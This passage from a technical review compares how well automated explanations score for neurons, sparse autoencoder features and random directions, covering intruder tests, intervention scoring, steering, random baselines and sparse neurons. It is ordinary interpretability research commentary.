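The study includes no neurons or random directions, so its 65% can only be compared with the 20% expected from guessing. As in detection, random directions would need a rule for when they count as active.

### What an intruder judge responds to

An intruder judge can have the opposite bias to an embedding model, attending to the marked tokens in the passages and ignoring the context. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found this bias when testing features from a model that predicts protein structure, where the tokens are amino acids. Over 5,640 trials on 141 learned features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were marked was right 36.3% of the time. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched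 that of the genuine passages, Claude did no better than guessing. The prompt's instruction to start from the identity of the amino acids probably strengthened the bias.

In language, the unit from the fuzzing example, which activates on "the" only in cooking instructions, could pass in the same way, because the judge could spot the intruder by seeing that a word other than "the" is marked.

The positions of the marks can also reveal the intruder, as Chen found for silent passages in fuzzing. When Jedryszek and Crook placed the intruder's marks at random in passages centred on the activation peak, a rule that used only the positions was right 80.4% of the time. They solved this by copying the positions from another of the feature's active passages, much like the matched marks that Chen later proposed, and the rule's accuracy fell to 20.4%. Paulo and Belrose matched only the number of marks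 and don't report how accurate such a rule would be on their trials.

Low scores can also be misleading. On 20 control features that track single amino acids, Claude's accuracy was 17% when it could write only 16 tokens before answering and 97% when it could write 512.

### Coordinates and neurons in related tests

Two related studies compare coordinates with learned directions. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) used the original word intruder test on word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. Annotators saw four words from one end of a coordinate or ICA component, plus an intruder from elsewhere. They found the intruder for 31% of the ends of word2vec's coordinates and 42% of the ends of ICA components. The researchers expected only one end of each component to have a theme. If so, the practical ceiling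 would be near 50%, and the 11-point gap would be fairly large. GPT-3.5 also found the intruder more often for ICA components. Word2vec's coordinates are more like those of the residual stream than like MLP neurons, because no activation function acts on each one separately.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the hidden units of transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The researchers treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and counted only the most active units on each token. In each trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten excerpts for one unit and ten for another, then had to decide which unit an eleventh excerpt belonged to, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

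Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts were each unit's ten strongest, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole activation range. This is consistent with a neuron's highest activations sharing one meaning while its weaker ones mix several. It also suggests that the large gap between neurons and learned features in fuzzing and detection depends partly on sampling every decile equally.

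The test didn't include random directions, so its result for the strongest excerpts doesn't show that neurons rank above them. In BERT, people found a theme in the top sentences of random directions as often as in those of neurons, so random directions might also do well on a test that uses only the strongest excerpts.

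## Intervention scores: predicting what a unit does to the output

Simulation, detection, fuzzing and the intruder test all deal with the text on which a unit is active. An explanation can instead describe how the unit affects later layers and so changes the network's predictions for the next token. Researchers test such explanations by altering the unit and examining the network's output.

Paulo and colleagues describe a learned feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. When they raise its activation, the model produces words associated with reputation. The text that activates the feature is harder to describe, and the feature's input-based explanation scored only 0.6 in detection. In the activating passages, a word about reputation is likely to come next. An explainer describing those passages would have to approximate everything the model computes in the earlier layers to predict such a word,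 whereas it can describe the feature's effect just by noticing a theme in a list of words.

A good description of the inputs that activate a neuron can also fail to show how the neuron affects the output. Bills and colleagues point out that a neuron that activates on full stops could be making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same simulation score in either case.

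### Putting simulated activations into the network

The original OpenAI study did include one test that involves the output. In ablation scoring, the researcher runs the network on a text three times: once normally, once with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, and once with them replaced by the neuron's average. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

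Here m(x) is the network's predictions at every position of text x, n is the neuron's activation, s(x) is the simulated activation and μ is the average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that averages the KL divergence of each of two distributions from their midpoint. AvgJSD is the average JSD over the positions in the text.

Suppose fixing the neuron at its average changes the predictions by 0.020, and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.005. The score is 1 − 0.005/0.020, or 0.75. If the simulated activations changed the predictions more than the average did, the score would be negative. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which adapts the score to image classifiers, notes that a perfect simulation gets 1 and random guessing should get 0.

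The simulator predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10, so its predictions must be converted to the neuron's own scale before they go into the network. Chen showed that this conversion can't change a correlation, but it matters here because the network uses the actual values. The two scores also treat errors differently. An error of a given size lowers the ablation score only slightly if the next word is already certain, but a lot if the neuron would have determined which of two words came next.

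Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead. They found correlation to be a reasonable substitute when scoring neurons, but this may not hold for learned features or random directions, which have no published ablation scores to compare against. Ablation scoring still requires an explanation of the inputs that activate a unit. The explanation "makes the model talk about reputation" would score badly, because a simulator can't easily tell from it which tokens activate the feature.

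### Two readings of GPT-4's explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, separates two readings of an explanation such as "years". The observational reading is that the neuron activates on all mentions of years and on nothing else. The causal reading is that the network uses the neuron to represent years.

For the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fitted the explanation. This test produced the precision of 0.64 and the recall of 0.50 for the 300 high-scoring explanations. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. GPT-4's explanations are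 therefore inaccurate but far from arbitrary.

Some of the errors have a pattern. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but the neuron responded about as strongly to words like "drastic" and "enormous". Another, explained as responding to days of the week, also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended to miss days that didn't follow "on". Most of the unexplained activations, though, were on text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

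The researchers also trained linear probes, which predict a concept from a weighted sum of neuron activations. With a single neuron, the probe's F1 score was 0.60 if GPT-4 had linked the neuron to the concept and 0.29 if the neuron was random. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69, so a probe trained on random neurons predicted the concept almost as well as one trained on neurons with matching explanations.

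For the causal test, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the network answer 2001. They wrote two tasks for each of six concepts, including numbers, locations and verbs, and used only inputs that the network answered correctly. They then measured how often swapping activations between 256 pairs of prompts produced the expected answer.

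Single neurons never changed the answer in this way, so the main comparison uses groups. The researchers ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to all of them, and compared the results with two baselines:

- The random baseline swapped the same number of neurons, chosen at random.
- The token-activation baseline swapped the neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens and low activations on the other tokens.

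On most tasks, the neurons selected through GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. The neurons selected for numbers did better than random ones but far worse than the token-activation baseline. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token-activation correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

Explanations of inputs may still be able to identify neurons with the right effects, since the token-activation baseline also uses only information about when neurons are active, and it worked well. That baseline had the advantage of reading activations from the test inputs themselves, but much of the failure still seems to come from GPT-4's explanations being a poor guide to which neurons respond to a concept. The measure is also strict. A swap counts only if the whole answer changes, so a neuron that made 2001 slightly more likely would get no credit. The random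 baseline consists of random neurons, so the experiment can't rank neurons against random directions.

### Scoring the text that an altered network writes

The intervention score of Paulo and colleagues tests a description of the effect directly. The network writes a few words with the unit altered and a few words without. If the explanation is right, a scorer that reads the altered text should find the explanation more probable:

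$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \mathcal{G}(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\right]$$

In this formula, x is a prompt, z is the explanation and p is the scorer's probability. 𝒢(x) is the distribution of texts that the normal network generates after the prompt, and 𝒢_I(x) is the distribution with the intervention I. If the scorer gives the explanation "reputation" a log-probability of −8 after the altered text and −10 after the normal text, the score is 2, meaning the explanation is about seven times as probable after the altered text. Surprisal scoring instead measures how much the explanation raises the probability of a text.

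For each feature, the researchers took 40 passages from across its activation range and cut each one off at the first token that activated the feature. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, received ten of these prompts and a list of the tokens whose probability increased most when the feature was raised, and summarised what the feature promotes. The network then generated up to eight tokens after each of the other 30 prompts, with and without the intervention. The scorer, the base version of the same Llama model, read each continuation followed by a sentence saying that the passage contained an amplified amount of X, where X was the explanation. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to X.

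A strong enough intervention makes any unit look interpretable. If one pushes the network so hard that it writes "glass glass glass" after every prompt, then "glass" is a perfect description of the effect, whatever the unit normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they define as

$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

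where p is now the network's normal prediction for the next token and p_I the altered one. The order matters, because KL divergence is not symmetric. If two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become equally likely, the strength is 0.37, whereas the reverse order gives 0.51. For every feature, a search adjusts the size of the push until the divergence is within 10% of the target.

Matching the vectors' length would be simpler, but it can give different results. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the same intervention from two different sets of feature activations and checked whether both versions switched Llama 3.1 8B between "is" and "are". One version caused a switch on 175 of 304 inputs. The other failed on 11 of those 175 when the researchers matched the total length of the vectors, but gave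 the same result as the first on every input when they matched the KL divergence. However, on 24 inputs involving "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token position gave the closest agreement.

For comparison with the learned features, Paulo and colleagues made a random top-k dictionary of 131,072 directions, as many as the trained dictionary has features. They drew unit-length directions uniformly at random and used each one for both reading and writing. On each token, they kept only the 50 most active directions, roughly the average number of active features in the trained dictionaries. They needed this limit because the procedure starts from the first token that activates the unit, and an unrestricted random direction would be active from the start. As a second baseline, they paired learned features with shuffled explanations.

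In layer 32, learned features scored higher than random directions, and their lead grew with stronger interventions. They also scored higher with their own explanations than with shuffled ones. Learned features in later layers had more explainable effects, probably because less computation separates them from the output. Random directions remained uninterpretable even in the late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to give a direction an effect that a short phrase can describe.

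The researchers plot these results without giving averages. The score is also a difference in log-probability with no upper limit, so this gap isn't comparable to the gap of about 0.2 between learned features and random directions in fuzzing. Learned features rank above random directions here, but the comparison left out neurons, which could rank above, below or between them.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores across learned features in layer 32. Many features with low fuzzing scores, such as the one for reputation, had effects that were easy to describe. The two scores apply to different explanations, one written from activating text and the other from changes in the output, so they can differ without either explanation being wrong. There was little correlation in early layers, because all the intervention scores were low, or in layer 41, for reasons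 the researchers couldn't identify.

### A fairer random push

Random directions also serve as a baseline in a simpler experiment that uses no explanations. Researchers push an activation vector a fixed distance along some direction and measure how much the output changes. Earlier studies found that pushes along learned features changed the output more than pushes along random directions, which seemed to show that the features matter more to the network.

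Daniel (2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, mostly at layer 6 of the residual stream, and found that the result depended on how the random directions were drawn. Drawing them uniformly does not account for real activation vectors varying far more along some directions than others. For example, suppose a layer has 100 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. A uniformly random direction has on average 1% of its squared length along the high-variance coordinate, compared with about a third for a direction drawn to match the variation in the activations. If the network relies on that coordinate, the matched direction will have a much larger effect even though it doesn't correspond to any concept.

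An earlier attempt at a matched baseline had another flaw. It pushed the original activation towards a realistic random vector, which also removes part of the original activation, and that removal has a large effect of its own. Daniel instead generated two realistic random vectors and used the difference between them as the direction.

Over about 2 million tokens, learned features from every autoencoder Daniel tested changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Some changed it more than the matched directions did and some less, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features were active per token. Features from sparser dictionaries had stronger effects, but Daniel notes that they might simply lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

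Replacing an activation vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it generally had an effect on the output similar to that of the better baseline, a matched random push, although the results varied between layers. Researchers had regarded the reconstruction's effect as a pathology of autoencoders because it was much larger than the effect of a uniformly random push of the same length.

The same objection partly applies to the random dictionary of Paulo and colleagues, because its directions are uniformly random. Matching the KL divergence removes any advantage that learned features have in the size of their effects. But a uniformly random direction may need a much larger push to reach the same divergence, and a large push in an unusual direction could produce gibberish. Nobody has scored matched random directions this way, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. The choice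 of baseline also matters in causal editing, where researchers have compared trained dictionaries with frozen random ones.

### Explanations written from the output side

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared explanations based on inputs with two kinds based on outputs. The cheaper of these, vocabulary projection, needs only the direction v that a unit writes:

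$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

In its last step, the network uses the matrix W_U to turn an activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest and lowest entries of w show which tokens the unit promotes and suppresses, and an explainer summarises those tokens. The other method raises the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

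One example is a feature that activates on text about bidding and competition and promotes the word "war". Neither description is complete alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases like "bidding war" and "trade war". Among 100 features whose explanations had passed the researchers' tests, the explanation of what activates the feature and the explanation of what it promotes were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, one explanation complemented the other or stated it more generally.

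Vocabulary projection also works for features that never activate on the available text. The researchers wrote prompts from output-based explanations and promoted tokens, which activated 62% of such features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and 9% of those in its MLP layers.

They tested every explanation in two ways. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The explanation passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the network wrote three sets of texts, one with the unit amplified and two with other random units amplified, at matched KL divergences. The explanation passed if a judge model used it to pick the set written with the unit amplified. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows how often explanations passed.

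| Units | Input-based explanation, input test | Input-based explanation, output test | Vocabulary projection, input test | Vocabulary projection, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, Gemma 2 2B residual stream | 57% | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| Learned features, Gemma 2 2B MLP layers | 50% | 35% | 21% | 37% |
| Learned features, Llama 3.1 8B residual stream | 30% | 72% | 18% | 64% |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86% | 37% | 71% | 46% |

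Input-based explanations always did better on the input test. Vocabulary projection usually did better on the output test, but not for the features in Llama 3.1 8B. Joining the explanations from all three methods gave the best output results for every group of learned features, at 67%, 50% and 75%. For neurons, the joined explanation reached 45%, about the same as vocabulary projection alone.

On the output test, neurons scored well below residual-stream features but close to features from MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers make only gradual changes to the residual stream, which would make any unit there harder to steer. If so, the neurons scored low more because they are in MLP layers than because they are neurons. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the neurons and the learned features come from different models.

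The neurons' 86% on the input test is even less comparable with the features' scores. A learned feature can easily be inactive on all ten sentences, in which case the averages tie at zero and the explanation fails. A neuron has some activation on almost every sentence, so even an irrelevant explanation would pass about half the time. A random direction would have the same advantage.

The output test has no such bias towards dense units, and it uses the same few open-ended prompts for every unit, so it needs no rule for when a random direction counts as active. Researchers could run it on all three kinds of unit in one model, but nobody has published that comparison.

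### Interpretability scores and steering

Researchers often want explanations so that they can steer a model, for instance by amplifying a feature for cakes to make it write about cakes. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether sparse autoencoders with more interpretable features are better for steering. The study trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each one, it compared the SAEBench interpretability score, which resembles detection, with a steering score. A judge model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

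The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of dictionaries that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. So the more interpretable dictionary was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest dictionaries and disappeared among those with more than 500 active features per token.

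Many learned features have little effect on the output, so the researchers then selected features that noticeably changed how confident the model was about its next token. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. The correlation between a dictionary's interpretability and its gain from this selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

The paper takes this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best, but the gain is a percentage, so it depends on the starting score. A dictionary that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100% but still steers better. Interpretability could therefore have a near-zero correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with the final steering score.

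Evidence about individual features points more clearly to a difference between when a feature is active and what it does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a feature. The first used the weight that a probe gives the feature, which reflects how the feature's activation varies with a concept. The second used the gradient of the output with respect to the feature on the prompt in question. Predictions from the gradient had smaller errors in every model and got the direction of the effect right far more often.

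## How the choice of random baseline and the sparsity of units change the gap

Researchers have compared learned features with at least seven kinds of random baseline, from plain random directions to fully trained dictionaries. The gap is wide for plain random directions and almost vanishes for fully trained dictionaries. Neuron scores also depend on sparsity, rising when only the strongest few neurons on each token count as active.

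### Seven baselines, ordered by what they may learn

An autoencoder's encoder contains the directions its hidden units read from and their biases, which together determine when each unit is active. Its decoder contains the directions the units write to. Simulation, detection and fuzzing use only the encoder's output, so the decoder can affect these scores only by influencing what the encoder learns during training.

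| Baseline | What training can change | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Nothing | Whether learned features beat an arbitrary weighted sum |
| Random direction with a negative bias and ReLU | Nothing | Whether being inactive on most tokens explains their lead |
| Random top-k dictionary | Nothing | The same, when units compete to be active |
| Frozen random encoder | Thresholds and writing directions | Whether the reading directions need to be learned |
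| Frozen random decoder | Reading directions and thresholds | Whether the writing directions need to be learned |
| Decoder kept near its random start | As above, plus small turns of the writing directions | Whether the writing directions need to move far |
| Dictionary trained on a network with random weights | The whole dictionary, but not the network | Whether the score depends on anything the network learned |

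The last four baselines all involve training, so a tie with one of them doesn't show that random directions are as explainable as learned features.

### Making random directions sparse

The simplest way to make a random direction sparse is to subtract a constant from its activation and replace negative results with zero. If the activations follow a bell curve around zero, subtracting two standard deviations leaves the direction active on 2.3% of tokens, and subtracting three leaves it active on 0.13%. This can make the direction as sparse as any learned feature, but it doesn't change which tokens activate it most strongly.

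The researchers who compared five kinds of direction in Pythia-70M had tried this earlier in 2023, in an MLP layer of the same model. They gave random directions and neurons a negative bias similar in relative size to the biases of the learned features. This raised simulation scores on top-and-random sets slightly at best. They also removed the bias from the learned features. Those features still clearly beat random directions and neurons on top-and-random sets, but their explanations became almost useless for predicting activations in random passages.

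The reading directions therefore contributed more to the lead on mixed sets than sparsity did, at least for this dictionary of 2,048 features. A bias should help the simulator by removing weak activations that look like noise, but the test may understate this benefit because the protocol's filter on random passages makes the test harder for sparser units.

A random top-k dictionary also makes random directions sparse, but without a fixed cutoff. If 50 of 131,072 directions count as active on each token, the average direction is active on 0.04% of tokens. The two rules differ most on unusually long activation vectors, such as the one at GPT-2's first position, which is about 29 times the typical length. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, nearly half of all random directions would be active on such a vector if it had no special orientation. Length doesn't affect the top-k rule, because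 multiplying a vector by 29 doesn't change which directions have the largest activations.

The random dictionary in Gemma 2 9B still scored only a few hundredths above chance in fuzzing and detection. So far, neither form of sparsity alone has raised the scores of random directions much.

### Freezing one half of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, let some parts of the dictionary learn and held others at random values. They trained each version on 500 million tokens of web text, using the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Each dictionary had 73,728 features. All the versions shared the same data order and training settings. There were four of them:

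- The ordinary dictionary learned everything.
- In the frozen-encoder version, each unit read a fixed random direction and learned only its threshold and what to write.
- In the frozen-decoder version, each unit wrote a fixed random direction and learned what to read.
- In the soft-frozen version, each unit could also turn its writing direction, but only while its cosine similarity with the random start stayed at 0.8 or more.

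To score explanations, they drew 200 features at random from each version, with about 160 features active per token. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 top passages. The scoring was essentially detection. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini used the description to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths.

With BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, the ordinary dictionaries had an average accuracy of 0.90 and the soft-frozen ones 0.88 (the paper's abstract gives 0.87). With a standard deviation of 0.1 between features, the difference between two averages, each over 200 features, would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.02, so a gap of 0.02 is barely detectable. The explanation scores also come from a single training run per version. The soft-frozen and frozen-encoder features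 included some for future events and deadlines, measurements, and words about kindness.

The frozen-encoder version scored much lower. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so its median is at most 0.7, at least 0.2 below the ordinary dictionary's average. Of the three versions, this one is the closest to scoring random directions, because each unit's activation still depends on a random weighted sum of the coordinates. In the other two, the encoder can learn when each unit should be active, which is what a detection score measures. The study therefore provides evidence for a large gap between learned features and random directions, even though its headline comparison shows almost none.

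Some frozen-encoder features scored quite well, however. In the random top-k dictionary, three quarters of the units scored 0.59 or less in detection, so the share scoring above 0.7 must have been far below 30% unless the top quarter was unusually spread out. The frozen encoder's learned thresholds may have helped by letting each unit activate only on the strongest part of its range. But the two studies also used different models, explainers and test passages, so the difference can't be attributed to the thresholds alone.

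### How random is a near-random dictionary?

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary dictionary train. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its writing directions were still close to where they started. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder gets most of its performance from small adjustments to random directions rather than from discovering new ones.

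They also calculate that the soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of including a given target direction. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The chance that a target has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting points is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

A direction can move a long way towards a target without reaching it, though. If u is the starting direction and w is a target perpendicular to it, the limit allows

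$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,w$$

This v has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target, about 29 times that of a typical random direction. So the soft-frozen decoder can contain a lot of learned information, in addition to everything in its encoder.

Tighter limits leave less room for this. At a limit of 0.95, the similarity with a perpendicular target can reach only 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 at that limit, but accuracy on a test of how well single features track known concepts fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. This supports the researchers' view that features can score well on some standard measures without their writing directions moving far. The researchers didn't rescore explanations at the tighter limits.

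The directions an autoencoder learns can reconstruct activation vectors well even when most of them differ from the directions that generated the data. In one experiment, researchers generated artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%.

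### Causal editing

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries could be used to edit a model's output about a city. For a statement such as "Paris is in France", a trained mask selects which features of "Paris" to replace with their values for "Tokyo". The ideal edit changes the model's output to place Paris in Japan but keeps French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

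These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries, averaged over three training runs:

| Dictionary | Explained variance, Gemma layer 12 | Editing, Gemma layer 12 | Editing, Gemma layer 19 | Editing, Llama 3 8B layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

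An edit that does nothing never changes the target fact and always preserves the others, so it scores 0.5. Nearly all the results in the last two columns are close to 0.5, which means the editing method hardly worked there with any dictionary. The near-ties are therefore weak evidence about whether trained dictionaries are better.

At layer 12, which is more informative, the frozen encoder improved on 0.5 by roughly two thirds as much as the trained dictionary did, and the frozen decoder by about a quarter as much. The soft-frozen dictionary matched the trained one. Across all the models, layers and designs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on causal editing and in all 30 on explained variance.

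These edits also differ from the ones used to compute intervention scores, where learned features clearly beat a random dictionary. The mask can select many features at once, and a large enough group of random directions can approximate almost any change to an activation vector. Success in causal editing shows that a dictionary contains a useful group of features, while an intervention score measures how well a short description fits the effect of a single feature.

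### Trained dictionaries in untrained networks

The remaining baseline keeps the autoencoder intact and randomises the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions:

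- One had the weights from before training began.
- Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix.
- A third was the same except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

They also ran a noise control that gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the network's activations contained no information about the text.

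For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control was near chance. Detection results were similar. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as model size increased.

The noise control helps to explain the high scores. A random network still receives the same vector every time a word appears, and the residual stream carries that vector forward, so an autoencoder can learn units for particular words. Heap and colleagues also show that multiplying by a weight matrix preserves a sparse mixture. If the input is Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries and D holds the directions they write to, then

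$$W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions change, but the same few entries of z still produce the result. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network even made the data easier to represent sparsely. The researchers don't determine how much of their finding comes from structure already in the text and how much comes from the random network.

Many of the features found in random networks respond to a single word. One activates on "papers", whether the word refers to academic papers, abrasive papers or vehicle documents. Another activates on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the explainer described it as responding to people or entities with authority over something.

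To measure how concentrated a feature is on particular words, the researchers used token entropy. Let p_w be the share of a feature's total activation, in its most activating examples, that falls on token w. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. If its activation were spread equally over four tokens, the entropy would be 1.39 with natural logarithms.

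Entropy distinguished trained networks from random ones much better than fuzzing scores did. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later features depend less on individual words. Features in random networks generally had lower entropy and didn't become more complex with depth, and those that responded to a wider range of words tended to have worse explanations. Some features in trained networks had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores because they responded to many different words that fit one description.

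Token entropy measures abstraction only indirectly. A feature that activates on "the" only in cooking instructions would have an entropy of 0, just like one that activates on every "the". But Heap and colleagues' results show that a dictionary can get high explanation scores by identifying words, even if the network hasn't learned anything.

Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer seems to conflict with this. Heap and colleagues report that its explanation scores separated the trained network from a random one. To make the random network, Anthropic's researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, then trained a new dictionary on the result. They couldn't explain some of its features, which activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX. But like Heap and colleagues, they found many single-word features, such as ones for "span", "file" and "nature". Heap and colleagues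 also found the larger gaps in small models, and a one-layer transformer is very small.

Together with the frozen encoder, these results suggest that learning the reading directions matters a great deal to the score. Random reading directions in a trained Gemma model mostly scored poorly, while learned reading directions in a random Pythia model could score as well as those in the trained Pythia model. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ. Neither study scored neurons.

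### Sparser neurons

Learned features differ from neurons in their directions and in how often they are active. To separate the two, one can leave the neurons' directions alone and count only the strongest activations. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for neurons in the hidden layers of MLP blocks, keeping the ten most active on each token. They compared them with unrestricted neurons and with learned features from autoencoders trained on the same blocks' outputs. The average scores on SAEBench's detection-style test were as follows:

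| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a network with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |
| Neurons, unrestricted | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, top 10 on each token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Learned features | 0.782 | 0.817 |

Without changing any neuron's direction, the top-10 rule removed about 85% of the gap between neurons and learned features in both models, leaving a gap of 0.01. If the result is right, most of the advantage of learned features on this test comes from their sparsity.

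The scoring method makes the result less certain. SAEBench uses plain accuracy, which depends on the mix of passages where the unit is active and passages where it is inactive. Unrestricted neurons are active in more of the random passages, so some of the improvement from the top-10 rule could come from a change in that mix. The paper also gives ranges of about ±0.25 beside these averages, far wider than the differences between the averages.

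Neurons and learned features differed less in a blinded human check. One annotator looked at the ten most activating texts for 50 units of each kind in Gemma and judged 14 unrestricted neurons, 18 top-10 neurons and 15 learned features to be interpretable. But earlier tests have found that looking only at top texts makes neurons seem more interpretable than they are. The annotator could usually recognise an unrestricted neuron from the pattern of its activation values, but was poor at telling top-10 neurons from learned features.

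With the weaker activations discarded, the ten strongest neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the MLP block's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama, whereas the autoencoders explained 70% and 59%. Explanations of top-10 neurons may be almost as accurate as explanations of learned features, but they cover much less of what the layer computes.

That trade-off disappears if the network itself has to work with only a few active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* trains a five-layer language model in this way on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons but uses only the eight most active on each token:

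$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\mathrm{in}}x)\big)$$

The discarded activations never reach the rest of the network, so explanations of the active neurons don't leave anything out. GPT-4o mini described 100 random neurons from this model and from three ordinary dense models, then used each description to classify 20 new passages.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | 95% interval |
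|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons per token | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making the dense model 32 times as wide raised accuracy by 0.10, and making the wide model sparse raised it by another 0.20, which is far outside the intervals. Sparsity helps when neurons are trained with it. The bias test on random directions couldn't show this because nothing in that test could adapt.

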